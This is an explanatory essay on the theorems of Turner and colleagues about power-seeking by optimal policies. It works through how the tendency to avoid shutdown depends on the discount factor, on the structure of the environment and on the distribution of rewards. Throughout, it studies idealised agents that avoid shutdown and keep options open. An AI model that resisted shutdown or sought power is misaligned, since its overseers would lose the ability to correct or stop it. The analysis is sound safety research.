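# Are Farsighted Optimal Policies a Realistic Model of Capable Agents?

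## What does it mean to treat a capable agent as a farsighted optimal policy?

A farsighted optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats when the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Researchers in AI safety have used such policies as idealised models of highly capable AI systems, and have proved theorems about how the policies behave. The best-known results show that in many environments, and for most goals, an optimal policy seeks power, in the sense that it avoids shutdown and keeps its options open. Alexander Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) began this line of work. How far the theorems apply to real AI systems depends on how closely those systems resemble the model.

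### States, actions and reward

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. At each step the agent is in one of a fixed set of states, takes an action, and moves to the next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a delivery robot, a state might record its position, load and battery charge. Some MDPs contain terminal states, which the agent can never leave. Modellers usually represent shutdown as one of these.

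A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. Once it reaches a terminal state, it receives the same number at every step forever. The numbers represent everything the modeller assumes the agent wants, so the reward function includes any scruples the agent has.

A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state. To compare policies, the modeller needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual score is the discounted sum:

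value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If chance affects the rewards, the score is the expected value of this sum. A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount factor if no other policy scores higher from any state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy.

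### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Turner calls an agent farsighted when its discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward 1,000 steps away by about 0.00004. With γ at 0.999, the reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers often use to measure how far into the future the agent cares. *POMRL* (2022), for example, calls it the effective planning horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. The length of a step depends on the model, so a horizon of 100 steps is under two minutes if the agent acts once a second and more than three months if it acts once a day.

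Roughly a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it is not a cut-off. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of steps after which no more than a small chosen fraction ε of the total weight remains. With ε at 10%, this is 22 steps for γ = 0.9, 230 for 0.99 and about 2,300 for 0.999.

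Small differences in γ can therefore matter a lot. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planners on tasks where gathering observations before committing is useful. One planner puts extra value on information and the other considers only reward. At γ = 0.9 they behaved identically, making about two observations on the first task and six on the second, because the useful observations were too far ahead to affect their choices. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rate was higher by 22 percentage points on the first task and 7 on the second, similar to its advantage without discounting.

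A discount factor γ can represent an agent's chance of surviving each step rather than its impatience, as Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% risk of not surviving each step and an expected lifetime of 100 steps.

### Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies

There are two standard ways to take patience to its limit, and the theorems apply to them differently. One is to drop discounting and score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless future. A policy that maximises this score is average-optimal. Anything temporary has no effect on the average, however long it lasts, so a million bad steps on the way to a good terminal state don't lower the policy's score.

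The other limit keeps discounting but requires a policy to stay optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give a small example that distinguishes the two limits. An agent chooses once among three actions, all of which lead to the same terminal state with reward 0.

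| Action | Rewards in order | Discounted value | Value as γ nears 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then 0 for ever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8, then 0 for ever | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 | 0 |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 for ever | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 | 0 |

All three actions are average-optimal because each has an average reward of zero, but only the first is Blackwell-optimal. In general, every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but not the reverse. The best action also changes more than once as patience grows. The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except at exactly 3/4, where it ties with the third.

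In this example, any discount factor γ above 3/4 is close enough to 1 for an optimal policy to be Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that such a threshold exists for every finite MDP with a given reward function, though their general bound on it can be extremely close to 1. No single threshold works for all reward functions. Turner shows this with two end states worth 1 and 1−ε, where the better one is slightly further away. If the rewards are 1 and 0.9999, an agent with a γ of 0.999, which is very patient by ordinary standards, still chooses the nearer, smaller reward, while a Blackwell-optimal policy would choose the larger one.

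For most purposes, the two limits differ little. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) notes that a theorem about average-optimal policies does not directly cover discount factors near 1, but he proves that for almost all reward functions, the same long-run outcome is best under both criteria. Exceptions require ties in average reward. The route to that outcome can still differ, because an average-optimal policy can take longer to reach it without lowering its average reward.

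### Why theorists chose optimal policies

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some actions, such as staying operational or acquiring resources, help with a wide range of goals. In Turner's example, a traveller who must get quickly to a randomly chosen spot on Earth will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, wherever the spot is. If the claim holds for AI systems, a system could have reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

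In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that this idea contains two claims that need separate support: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue those things. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

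Modelling the agent as an optimal policy closes much of this gap by assumption. The reward function already contains all the agent's concerns, and the optimal policy takes whichever action scores best overall. If an action is strictly best under most reward functions, then most optimal agents take it, and we need to show nothing more about their psychology. The argument then depends on whether the reward functions counted resemble the goals real systems have, and whether real systems optimise anything. Thorstad mentions doubt about the second point but does not pursue it.

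An action that would help an optimal agent reach many goals may not be the one it is most likely to choose. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) describes a student who can go to college and then pick one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school leaves more options open, since the student could still attend college afterwards. Yet if every way of rewarding the three careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best two times in three. Turner therefore defines instrumental convergence by what optimal agents are more likely to do from a given starting point, rather than by which states offer the most options.

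In the paper's 2021 successor, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues defended optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise highly intelligent agents, and as a way to study what behaviour a reward function and a discount factor incentivise. Their main reason was that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is meant to bring learned policies closer to optimality. They added that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

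Treating an agent as an optimal policy is also convenient for theorists. The environment, the reward function and γ determine the set of optimal policies, so a theorist can reason about that set without knowing anything about the system's architecture, training data or typical errors. This allows general theorems, but they leave out details that a particular system's behaviour may depend on.

### Three idealisations that are easy to confuse

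The model separates caring about the future from foreseeing it well, though the everyday word "farsighted" covers both. The discount factor determines how much the agent cares about later reward. Planning depth is how many steps ahead it can work out the consequences of its actions. State valuation is its estimate of how much reward it can obtain from a state onward. A farsighted optimal policy is ideal in all three respects, but a real agent might fall short in any one of them alone.

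A chess program's objective may depend only on the result of the game, with no preference for an early win, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Yet the program can search only so many moves ahead. At the edge of its search it has to estimate who is winning, and that estimate is its state valuation.

Planning depth and state valuation can substitute for each other. An agent with perfect valuations needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of each next state already sums up everything that follows, while an agent that can search all the way to the end needs no valuations. Deep search is hard, though. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes planners that consider only action sequences of some fixed length W, and bounds the data they need by an amount that grows as the number of actions raised to the power W. With ten actions, each extra step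 of depth multiplies that part of the bound by ten. Neither deeper search nor better valuation changes how much the agent cares about the future.

In the comments under the 2019 post, a user called SebastianG took Turner's theorems to mean that an agent seeks powerful states only up to the limit of its farsightedness. Turner replied that by farsightedness he meant γ, so that a reward r received k steps ahead counts as γᵏr, and that his theorems assume the agent computes the optimal policy for whatever γ it has. He suggested that SebastianG was thinking of an agent that can work out policies only within k steps of its current state, and SebastianG agreed that the two had been mixed up. Turner added that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent with this limited foresight. Limited foresight therefore need not weaken power-seeking, because an agent that cannot see where it will end up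 has a reason to gather resources that an agent that can see a direct route may lack.

The confusion is understandable, because reinforcement learning researchers use γ for more than one purpose. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) calls a low discount factor a shallow planning horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lowers γ when the agent's learned model is poor, so that the planner relies less on predictions about the distant future. In one calculation, for worlds with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed limit on the planner's losses was tightest at a planning γ of 0 when the agent had fewer than 50,000 samples. With more than 900,000 samples, it was tightest at the full 0.99. The standard of success stayed the same, and only the quality of the model changed. A low γ in an engineer's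 code is therefore weak evidence of the trained system's goals.

Errors in valuing options raise a separate problem. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Going left gives access to two end states that are easy to find. Going right gives access to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal policy treats all three as available. A learner that starts by acting at random will almost certainly never find the two hidden ones, so going left offers it more real choice, however patient it is.

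### A small world for testing the assumptions

The effect of each assumption is easiest to see in a simple MDP. From the start state, the agent can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays for good, or carry on. If it carries on, it passes through k waiting states, one per step, with nothing to decide. It then chooses one of three end states and stays there for good.

The environment is deterministic and has no other agents. The reward function assigns shutdown a reward as it does any other state, and under some reward functions shutdown is the best state. Carrying on lets the agent choose among three permanent outcomes, but adds a delay whose length depends on k. The waiting states also have rewards, good or bad, which affect which policy is optimal under discounting but not under average reward.

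All three idealisations matter here. The discount factor sets how much the end states count relative to what comes before them. An agent needs a planning depth of k + 1 steps to see the end states from the start. If its depth is smaller, it has to rely on its estimate of the value of continuing, which may be too high or too low.

### The objection

Critics of the theorems say that real agents are not farsighted optimal policies, so results about such policies may show little about the systems people build. Turner made part of this criticism himself in *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020), where he noted that his first results covered only "infinitely farsighted" agents, which care about average reward over time and do not favour the present. He called infinite farsightedness "a pretty unrealistic assumption".

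The first part of the objection is that real agents may not care only about average reward. They may discount the future, work on tasks that end, or care about what happens along the way, and then better options can be not worth a long wait. The second part is that real agents may fail to choose optimally, because they search too shallowly, misjudge how good states are, or do not pursue reward as the model assumes. Turner's 2020 post listed the simplifying assumptions behind his early theorems and marked infinite farsightedness as relaxed, but not the assumption that the agent is optimal. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his popular account of the theory. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement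 learning.

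## Which power-seeking theorems hold for every discount factor, and which only for average reward?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves some power-seeking theorems for every discount factor and others only for agents that care solely about average reward, so doubts about the average-reward assumption don't count against all of them. The theorems for every discount factor require a close match between the options an agent is comparing, which shutdown often lacks. The paper's conclusion about shutdown therefore depends on the average-reward theorems, which require much less of the environment.

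### Separating what an agent can do from what it wants

Proving something about many reward functions at once requires describing an agent's options without mentioning reward. The paper's running example is a world with eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, where the agent cannot stay, and an upper and a lower state beyond it. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these states or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to move to the lower one.

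A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state from a given starting point, with each visit multiplied by γ for every step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent enters the right room, goes to the lower state and stays there. The start gets a weight of 1, the entrance gets 0.9, and the lower state gets 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. If the agent shuts down instead, the start still gets 1 and the shutdown state gets 9. The weights always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

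A policy's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward, so the set of visit distributions available from a state lists all the agent's options there, whatever its goal. An option is non-dominated if it is strictly best for at least one reward function and discount factor. In the right room, for example, alternating between the upper and lower states is dominated, because it is never strictly better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward.

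### POWER

POWER measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, on average, if we drew its goal at random:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest value any policy achieves from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is an average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step. Without that factor, the quantity would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

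Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER at the shutdown state is then 1/2, the mean of one draw, because the agent has no choices there. At the lower right state it is 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. Neither value depends on γ.

The lower left state comes between them. If it has a higher reward than the upper left state, the agent stays put. If the upper state is better, the agent goes there, but it has to spend every second step back in the lower one. Averaging over the two cases gives

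POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

POWER here is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which cares only about the next step and can choose freely between the two states for that step. It falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, at γ = 1. So a more patient agent can have less POWER when it can't stay in a good state.

More often, patience raises POWER by giving distant choices more weight. In the small world described earlier, the agent can shut down at the start or pass through k waiting states and then choose one of three end states. With uniform rewards, POWER at the first waiting state is 1/2 + γᵏ⁻¹/4. With 11 waiting states, this is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at γ = 0.99. POWER at shutdown is 1/2, so carrying on leads to more POWER than shutting down at every γ between 0 and 1. This doesn't settle whether carrying on is optimal, because POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent has just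 entered, and the average over goals can be high even if the agent does badly on many of them.

The paper also proves that two states have similar POWER if each can reach the other in one step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1−γ, or 0.01 for an agent with a γ of 0.99. For patient agents, large changes in POWER come from moves that are slow or impossible to undo.

### What "most reward functions" means

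The figures above assume uniform rewards, and we don't know what distribution the goals of real AI systems would come from. Turner's earlier results required each state's reward to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues dropped this requirement by comparing each reward function with its permutations, the versions made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. A reward function with eight different rewards for eight states has 40,320 versions.

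One action is at least as good as another for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its versions strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. The paper compares this to a vote among the versions in which ties do not count.

A simple reward function is useful for testing such claims. Let one state have a reward of −1 and all the others 0. In the two-room world this "one bad state" function has eight versions, one for each place the bad state could be. Consider an agent choosing between the rooms, with any γ between 0 and 1:

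- If the bad state is the left entrance, the agent prefers the right room. The same is true if it is the lower left state, because every route through the left room passes through that state sooner or later.
- If the bad state is the right entrance, the agent prefers the left room.
- In the other five versions the two rooms tie, since the agent can avoid the bad state in both rooms or has already passed it.

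The right room wins by two votes to one.

This way of counting has limits, some of which the authors point out. It weights every version equally, although designers may be much more likely to specify some than others. "Most" guarantees only half of the versions that do not tie, which is weaker than its everyday sense. Separate comparisons also do not automatically combine, because the versions that rank one state above a second may not be the ones that rank the second above a third.

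### Results for every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, and Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. Both require one set of options to contain a copy of the other. We make a copy by swapping the labels of states in pairs and leaving any remaining labels unchanged. The right room contains a copy of the left room because we can swap the two entrances, the two upper states and the two lower states. The right room also lets the agent stay in the upper state there, an option the left room lacks.

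Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. Under Proposition 6.6, one state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward functions if its options contain a copy of the other's non-dominated options. Under Proposition 6.9, if the options that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action b, then for most reward functions a leads to at least as much POWER as b and is optimal at least as often.

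Proposition 6.9 has a side condition for each of its two conclusions. The conclusion about POWER requires that the agent be unable to return to its current state after taking b. The conclusion about optimality requires that no third action lead to the states that a and b open up. Otherwise, swapping rewards between those states would also change the value of the third action, which would confound the comparison between a and b.

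The proof works by pairing reward functions. Suppose that going left is strictly optimal under some reward function:

1. Swap the rewards of each left-room state and its partner in the right room.
2. The right room now offers the stream of rewards that made going left optimal, with every reward arriving at the same step as before.
3. The left room now offers nothing better than the right room used to offer, and that was worse.
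4. Shutdown keeps its old value, which was also worse.

Going right is therefore strictly optimal after the swap. The swap turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so right is better than left for at least as many reward functions as left is better than right. This holds for every discount factor γ, because the two reward streams match at every step.

This is also why the copy has to match step for step. If the right room had a longer corridor than the left one, the same rewards would arrive later, and a discounting agent would value them differently. Having more options does not make up for the delay. If outcomes depend on chance, their probabilities have to match too. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries "hard-to-satisfy" and contrast them with the average-reward conditions, which many structured environments meet.

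The propositions can still be useful where the match exists. The paper's example is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Immediately breaking the vase removes options the robot would otherwise keep, so Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to do it. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* has a similar example, in which a character chooses between red and blue gems. The blue gems lead to everything the red gems do and more, so most agents avoid the red gems at any discount factor.

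### Results for average reward

Temporary rewards don't affect an agent's long-run average reward. The average-reward theorems therefore replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run.

Multiplying a visit distribution by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 takes us from the discounted case to the average-reward case. For the policy of settling in the lower right state, the weights on the start, the entrance and the lower right state are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.9801 at γ = 0.99. In the limit they are 0, 0 and 1, so the states along the route get no weight, and this would be true even if the route were a million steps long.

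The two-room world has six recurrent state distributions. The agent can end up shut down, in the lower left state, in the upper right state or in the lower right state, or it can alternate forever within either room. None of these distributions includes either entrance.

The average-reward results again look for copies, but only among these long-run patterns:

- Proposition 6.12 is about POWER at γ = 1. If the long-run patterns available from a state contain a copy of another state's non-dominated patterns, it has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
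- Theorem 6.13 is about where average-optimal policies end up. If one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is average-optimal at least as often. The states in these two sets must not appear in any of the remaining non-dominated patterns.
- Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay for good. If the agent can also settle in at least one other state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is average-optimal at least as often as ending up in that single state. A third such state makes the tendency strict, in the sense that the reverse claim is false.

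*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* had already drawn the same contrast. At γ = 1, the paths that lead to the terminal states no longer have to match, which makes the condition much easier to meet. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three similar groups, one for each room, however far away each room is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can still prevent a match.

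The theorem concerns the long-run patterns an agent ends up in, so drawing a conclusion about actions takes another step. When two actions lead to separate sets of these patterns, the one that leads to the larger set tends to be average-optimal. But if the agent can reach the same patterns by several routes, the theorem does not determine which route it takes.

The same caution applies to Corollary 6.14. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room has many states in which it could stay forever, and an average-optimal robot tends not to settle in any given one. It may still pass through that state on its way to another.

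Shutdown is different because it is a terminal state. An agent that enters it cannot leave, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it. The paper uses this to get from Corollary 6.14 to the conclusion that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the argument with Pac-Man, where a ghost is about to catch the player on the left. Dying leads to a single terminal state that displays the final screen, while moving away keeps thousands of long-run patterns available. Staying alive is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. The argument depends on how the modeller represents death or shutdown, since splitting it into many states would change the count.

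### Both kinds of result in the small world

The small world with k waiting states does not meet the step-for-step condition, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply to it. An agent that shuts down stays in one state from the first step onward, but an agent that carries on has to leave the first waiting state after one step, so no way of carrying on is a copy of shutting down.

When there are two or more waiting states, the claim that carrying on is still optimal for most reward functions is false, not just unproven. The "one bad state" function is a counterexample. With k = 10, there are 15 states, any of which can be the bad one. If the bad state is shutdown, carrying on is better. If it is any of the ten waiting states, shutting down is better, because carrying on brings a loss that no later gain makes up for. In the other four versions, the choices tie. Shutting down is therefore better in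 ten versions and carrying on in only one, at every γ between 0 and 1, however close to 1 it is.

Now let the agent stay in the first waiting state for as long as it likes. If it stays there forever, it receives the same state's reward at every step, just as it does when shut down, so we can pair the two states and Proposition 6.9 applies. Suppose shutting down is strictly better than every way of carrying on. Then it is better than staying in the first waiting state forever, so the shutdown state has the higher reward. If we swap the two states' rewards, staying in the waiting state becomes worth what shutdown was worth before, and shutdown becomes worth less. Carrying on is then strictly better than shutting down, at any discount factor.

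The vote on the "one bad state" function also changes. If the bad state is any of the second to tenth waiting states, it no longer matters, because the agent can stop before reaching it. One version favours shutdown, one favours carrying on, and the rest tie. But if the agent could stop only in the second waiting state, the match would fail again because it would arrive one step too late, and shutdown would win by two votes to one.

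The all-γ result therefore covers shutdown when the agent's alternative lets it immediately enter a state where it can remain. A robot that refuses shutdown and stands still meets this condition only if nothing else in the MDP state changes. If the state includes a clock or a draining battery, the robot enters a new state at each step, and the exact match no longer holds.

Under average reward, we don't need to check any of this. In the original small world, the agent can end up in four places, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards all differ, shutdown is the best of the four in exactly a quarter of the versions, and carrying on is optimal in the other three quarters, for every k.

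This is more than the bare majority that Corollary 6.14 guarantees. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* gives a reason to expect a larger margin, which is that if a symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to take the action with more options. In the small world it occurs three times, since shutdown can trade places with any of the three end states. The 2021 paper treats the general idea more cautiously, as a question of whether a million such symmetries would guarantee a stronger incentive than one.

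### Does shutdown avoidance hold at any discount factor?

Thorstad uses the two-room world to present Proposition 6.9 as if it gave a ranking at every discount factor: for most reward functions, going right is optimal at least as often as going left, and going left at least as often as shutting down. In a footnote, he omits Corollary 6.14 because it would make his paper more mathematically demanding, and he judges that the omission preserves the original paper's meaning.

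The comparison between right and left is correct, but the comparison with shutdown is not. Proposition 6.9 would require a way of going left that has the same shape as shutting down, where the agent stays in a single state from the first step onward. The first state on the left is the entrance, where the agent cannot stay. The right room has the same problem.

The "one bad state" function shows that the claim about going left is false. If the bad state is shutdown, going left is better than shutting down. If it is the left entrance or the lower left state, shutting down is better, because an agent that goes left cannot avoid either state. The two choices tie in the other five versions of the function. So at every γ between 0 and 1, shutting down is better in two versions and going left is better in one.

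Thorstad is right about the corresponding ranking for POWER. POWER leaves out the reward of the current state, so it does not matter that the agent cannot stay at the entrance. From there it can move to the lower left state and remain, which has the same structure as remaining shut down. A lemma in the paper's appendix covers this case at every discount factor. The error is inferring which action is optimal from how much POWER the states have, since the reward at the entrance affects the choice but not the entrance's POWER.

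Thorstad's ranking of the actions holds under average reward, by Theorem 6.13, and the paper derives shutdown avoidance only for that case. TurnTrout made a similar distinction in 2019, writing that claims such as "most agents stay alive in Pac-Man" held only in the limit of farsightedness. Thorstad's broader objection to counting permutations does not depend on this distinction. But the distinction matters to anyone who doubts that real agents are extremely patient, because on Thorstad's reading of the theorem, that doubt would be irrelevant to shutdown.

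### What carries over to discount factors near 1

Real agents need not have a γ of exactly 1, so it matters whether the average-reward results still hold under slight discounting. The POWER results do, because POWER is continuous in γ up to and including γ = 1 (Lemma 5.3). If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment and the distribution of reward functions.

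That result is about POWER, and agents do not always choose the action that leads to more of it. An appendix to the paper gives an example with the same structure as the college and trade school story. Going north leads to a state that can reach three permanent outcomes, while going north-east leads to a state that can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going north-east, but going north is optimal only 1/3 of the time and going north-east 2/3 of the time.

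Going north is a longer way to reach the two outcomes that both routes share, so it is worth doing only if the third outcome is best. Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that POWER depends on the mean of what an agent could achieve, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

The optimality figures in this example are limits as γ approaches 1, where a wasted step still counts against a policy. Under average reward a wasted step would not matter, so going north would be optimal for every reward function, because the agent could still reach the best outcome under that function. Going north-east would be average-optimal only 2/3 of the time. The ranking of two actions can therefore reverse between average reward and a γ just below 1.

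The paper leaves this gap open. It suggests that future work might connect the probability that an action is average-optimal with the probability that it is optimal at γ near 1. It also conjectures, without proof, that optimal policies near γ = 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The "one bad state" function shows that the link is not automatic. In the small world with ten waiting states, it favours shutdown by ten votes to one at a γ of 0.999999. Under average reward, the ten votes for shutdown become ties, leaving only the one vote for carrying on. The results differ because several outcomes have the same average reward, and with discounting, temporary losses break the ties. When one long-run outcome has strictly the highest average reward, it is also the best one at every γ close enough to 1.

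How close γ must be to 1 depends on the reward function, so these results do not give a single discount factor above which most optimal agents avoid shutdown in every environment. The table lists what each result requires and what it implies about shutdown.

| Result | γ required | Condition on the environment | What follows for shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 (POWER of states) | Any γ from 0 to 1 | One state's options contain a step-for-step copy of the other's non-dominated options | For most reward functions, shutdown has no more POWER than a state where the agent can stay |
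| Proposition 6.9 (POWER and optimality of actions) | Any γ from 0 to 1 | The options after one action contain a step-for-step copy of those after the other, and the side conditions hold | Avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal if the alternative leads at once to a state where the agent can stay |
| Proposition 6.12 (POWER of states) | γ = 1 | One state's long-run patterns contain a copy of the other's non-dominated patterns | For most reward functions, shutdown has no more POWER than a state from which the agent can reach some place to settle |
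| Theorem 6.13 (destinations) | Average reward only | One set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining non-dominated patterns | Policies tend to end up in the larger set, however long the route |
| Corollary 6.14 (single states) | Average reward only | The agent can settle in shutdown or in at least one other state, and in at least two others for a strict tendency | Policies tend to avoid shutdown |
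| Lemma 5.3 (continuity of POWER) | Extends strict POWER comparisons from γ = 1 to γ close enough to 1 | Any finite MDP with bounded rewards | If avoiding shutdown leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does near 1, but it need not be optimal there |

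## How do an optimal agent's instrumental choices change as it becomes less patient?

As an optimal agent becomes less patient, its tendency to avoid shutdown weakens gradually, and faster the longer it must wait for the options that shutdown would remove. The average-reward theorems don't account for this wait, while the theorems for every γ require options to match step for step. The small world with k waiting states illustrates the cases between these two. Throughout, the agent still chooses perfectly, and only γ changes.

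### The small world at every discount factor

The agent either shuts down and stays there, or passes through k waiting states and then settles in the best of three end states. Let s be the reward of shutdown, w₁ to wₖ the rewards of the waiting states, and e the highest of the three end rewards. Multiplying the discounted sum that follows the first choice by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average per step. Shutting down is then worth s, and carrying on is worth

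(1−γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹wₖ) + γᵏe

The weights on the waiting states add up to 1−γᵏ, and the end state gets the remaining γᵏ. Carrying on is better whenever s is below the weighted average.

Now suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. The chance that a uniform draw falls below some number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the chance that carrying on is optimal equals its expected value. A waiting reward averages 1/2 and the best of three end rewards averages 3/4, which gives

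chance = (1−γᵏ)/2 + 3γᵏ/4 = 1/2 + γᵏ/4

| Waiting states (k) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.738 | 0.749 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.704 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.726 | 0.75 |

The last column matches the average-reward result, where carrying on is optimal with probability 3/4 however long the wait. But at any fixed γ below 1, the probability falls to about 1/2 if the wait is long enough. The excess over 1/2 halves about every 7 steps at γ = 0.9, every 69 steps at 0.99 and every 693 steps at 0.999. An agent with a γ of 0.99 therefore behaves much like the average-reward agent if its options are 20 steps away, but not if they are 500 steps away.

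Adding more end states does little to offset the delay. With n end states, the chance is 1/2 + γᵏ(n−1)/(2(n+1)), which is always below 1/2 + γᵏ/2. At γ = 0.9 and k = 20, even unlimited end states would raise the chance to only 0.56.

This limits a claim that *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* repeats from Turner's 2019 paper. In a textbook world with 11 states, 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding a particular state, which represents shutdown. According to the claim, if the agent has to act to prevent its own shutdown, the same fraction favours doing so, "no matter how complex the preventative action". That holds in the limit of farsightedness. But if prevention takes 20 steps in the small world and then gives access to ten end states, the probability that it is optimal falls from 0.91 as γ nears 1 to 0.83 at γ = 0.99 and 0.55 at γ = 0.9.

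The "one bad state" reward function can favour shutdown however close γ is to 1. This is consistent with the formula because all but one of that function's rewards are equal, or very nearly so, and uniform draws almost never produce such rewards.

### When the reward distribution reverses the tendency

In the table, the chance of carrying on never falls below 1/2, but this depends on the uniform distribution. In the December 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues prove that an environment's layout does not always determine which action is more likely to be optimal, because the answer can depend on the distribution from which each state's reward comes.

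One example in the paper uses a distribution that favors high rewards. The chance of a reward below x is x², so three quarters of rewards are above 1/2. At γ = 0.12, an optimal agent more often goes up, to a state with less POWER, than right, to a state with more. The paper and Turner's thesis put the chance of going up at about 91%, but that cannot be right. At γ = 0.12, the next state's reward gets 88% of the weight. Even if going up always led to the best possible rewards afterward and going right to the worst, going up would be optimal only about 66% of the time.

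The small world reproduces the reversal. With two waiting states, three end states, the same distribution and γ = 0.12, shutting down is optimal 50.8% of the time, even though POWER is lower at shutdown (0.667) than at the first waiting state (0.690). Shutdown remains the more likely choice up to a γ of about 0.33.

This happens because shutting down repeats a single reward forever, while carrying on gives a weighted average of several. Averaging pulls the result towards the mean, which is 2/3 for this distribution, and a single draw exceeds 2/3 about 56% of the time. The three end states raise the average, but at γ = 0.12 they arrive too late to have much weight. POWER, which depends on means, is still higher for carrying on.

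With a longer wait, the reversal also occurs in more patient agents. With 20 waiting states and γ = 0.9, carrying on is optimal 53% of the time under uniform rewards but only 48% under a distribution skewed toward high rewards. At γ = 0.99, it is optimal 70% and 69% of the time, respectively. Greater patience makes the tendency to carry on stronger and less sensitive to assumptions about reward.

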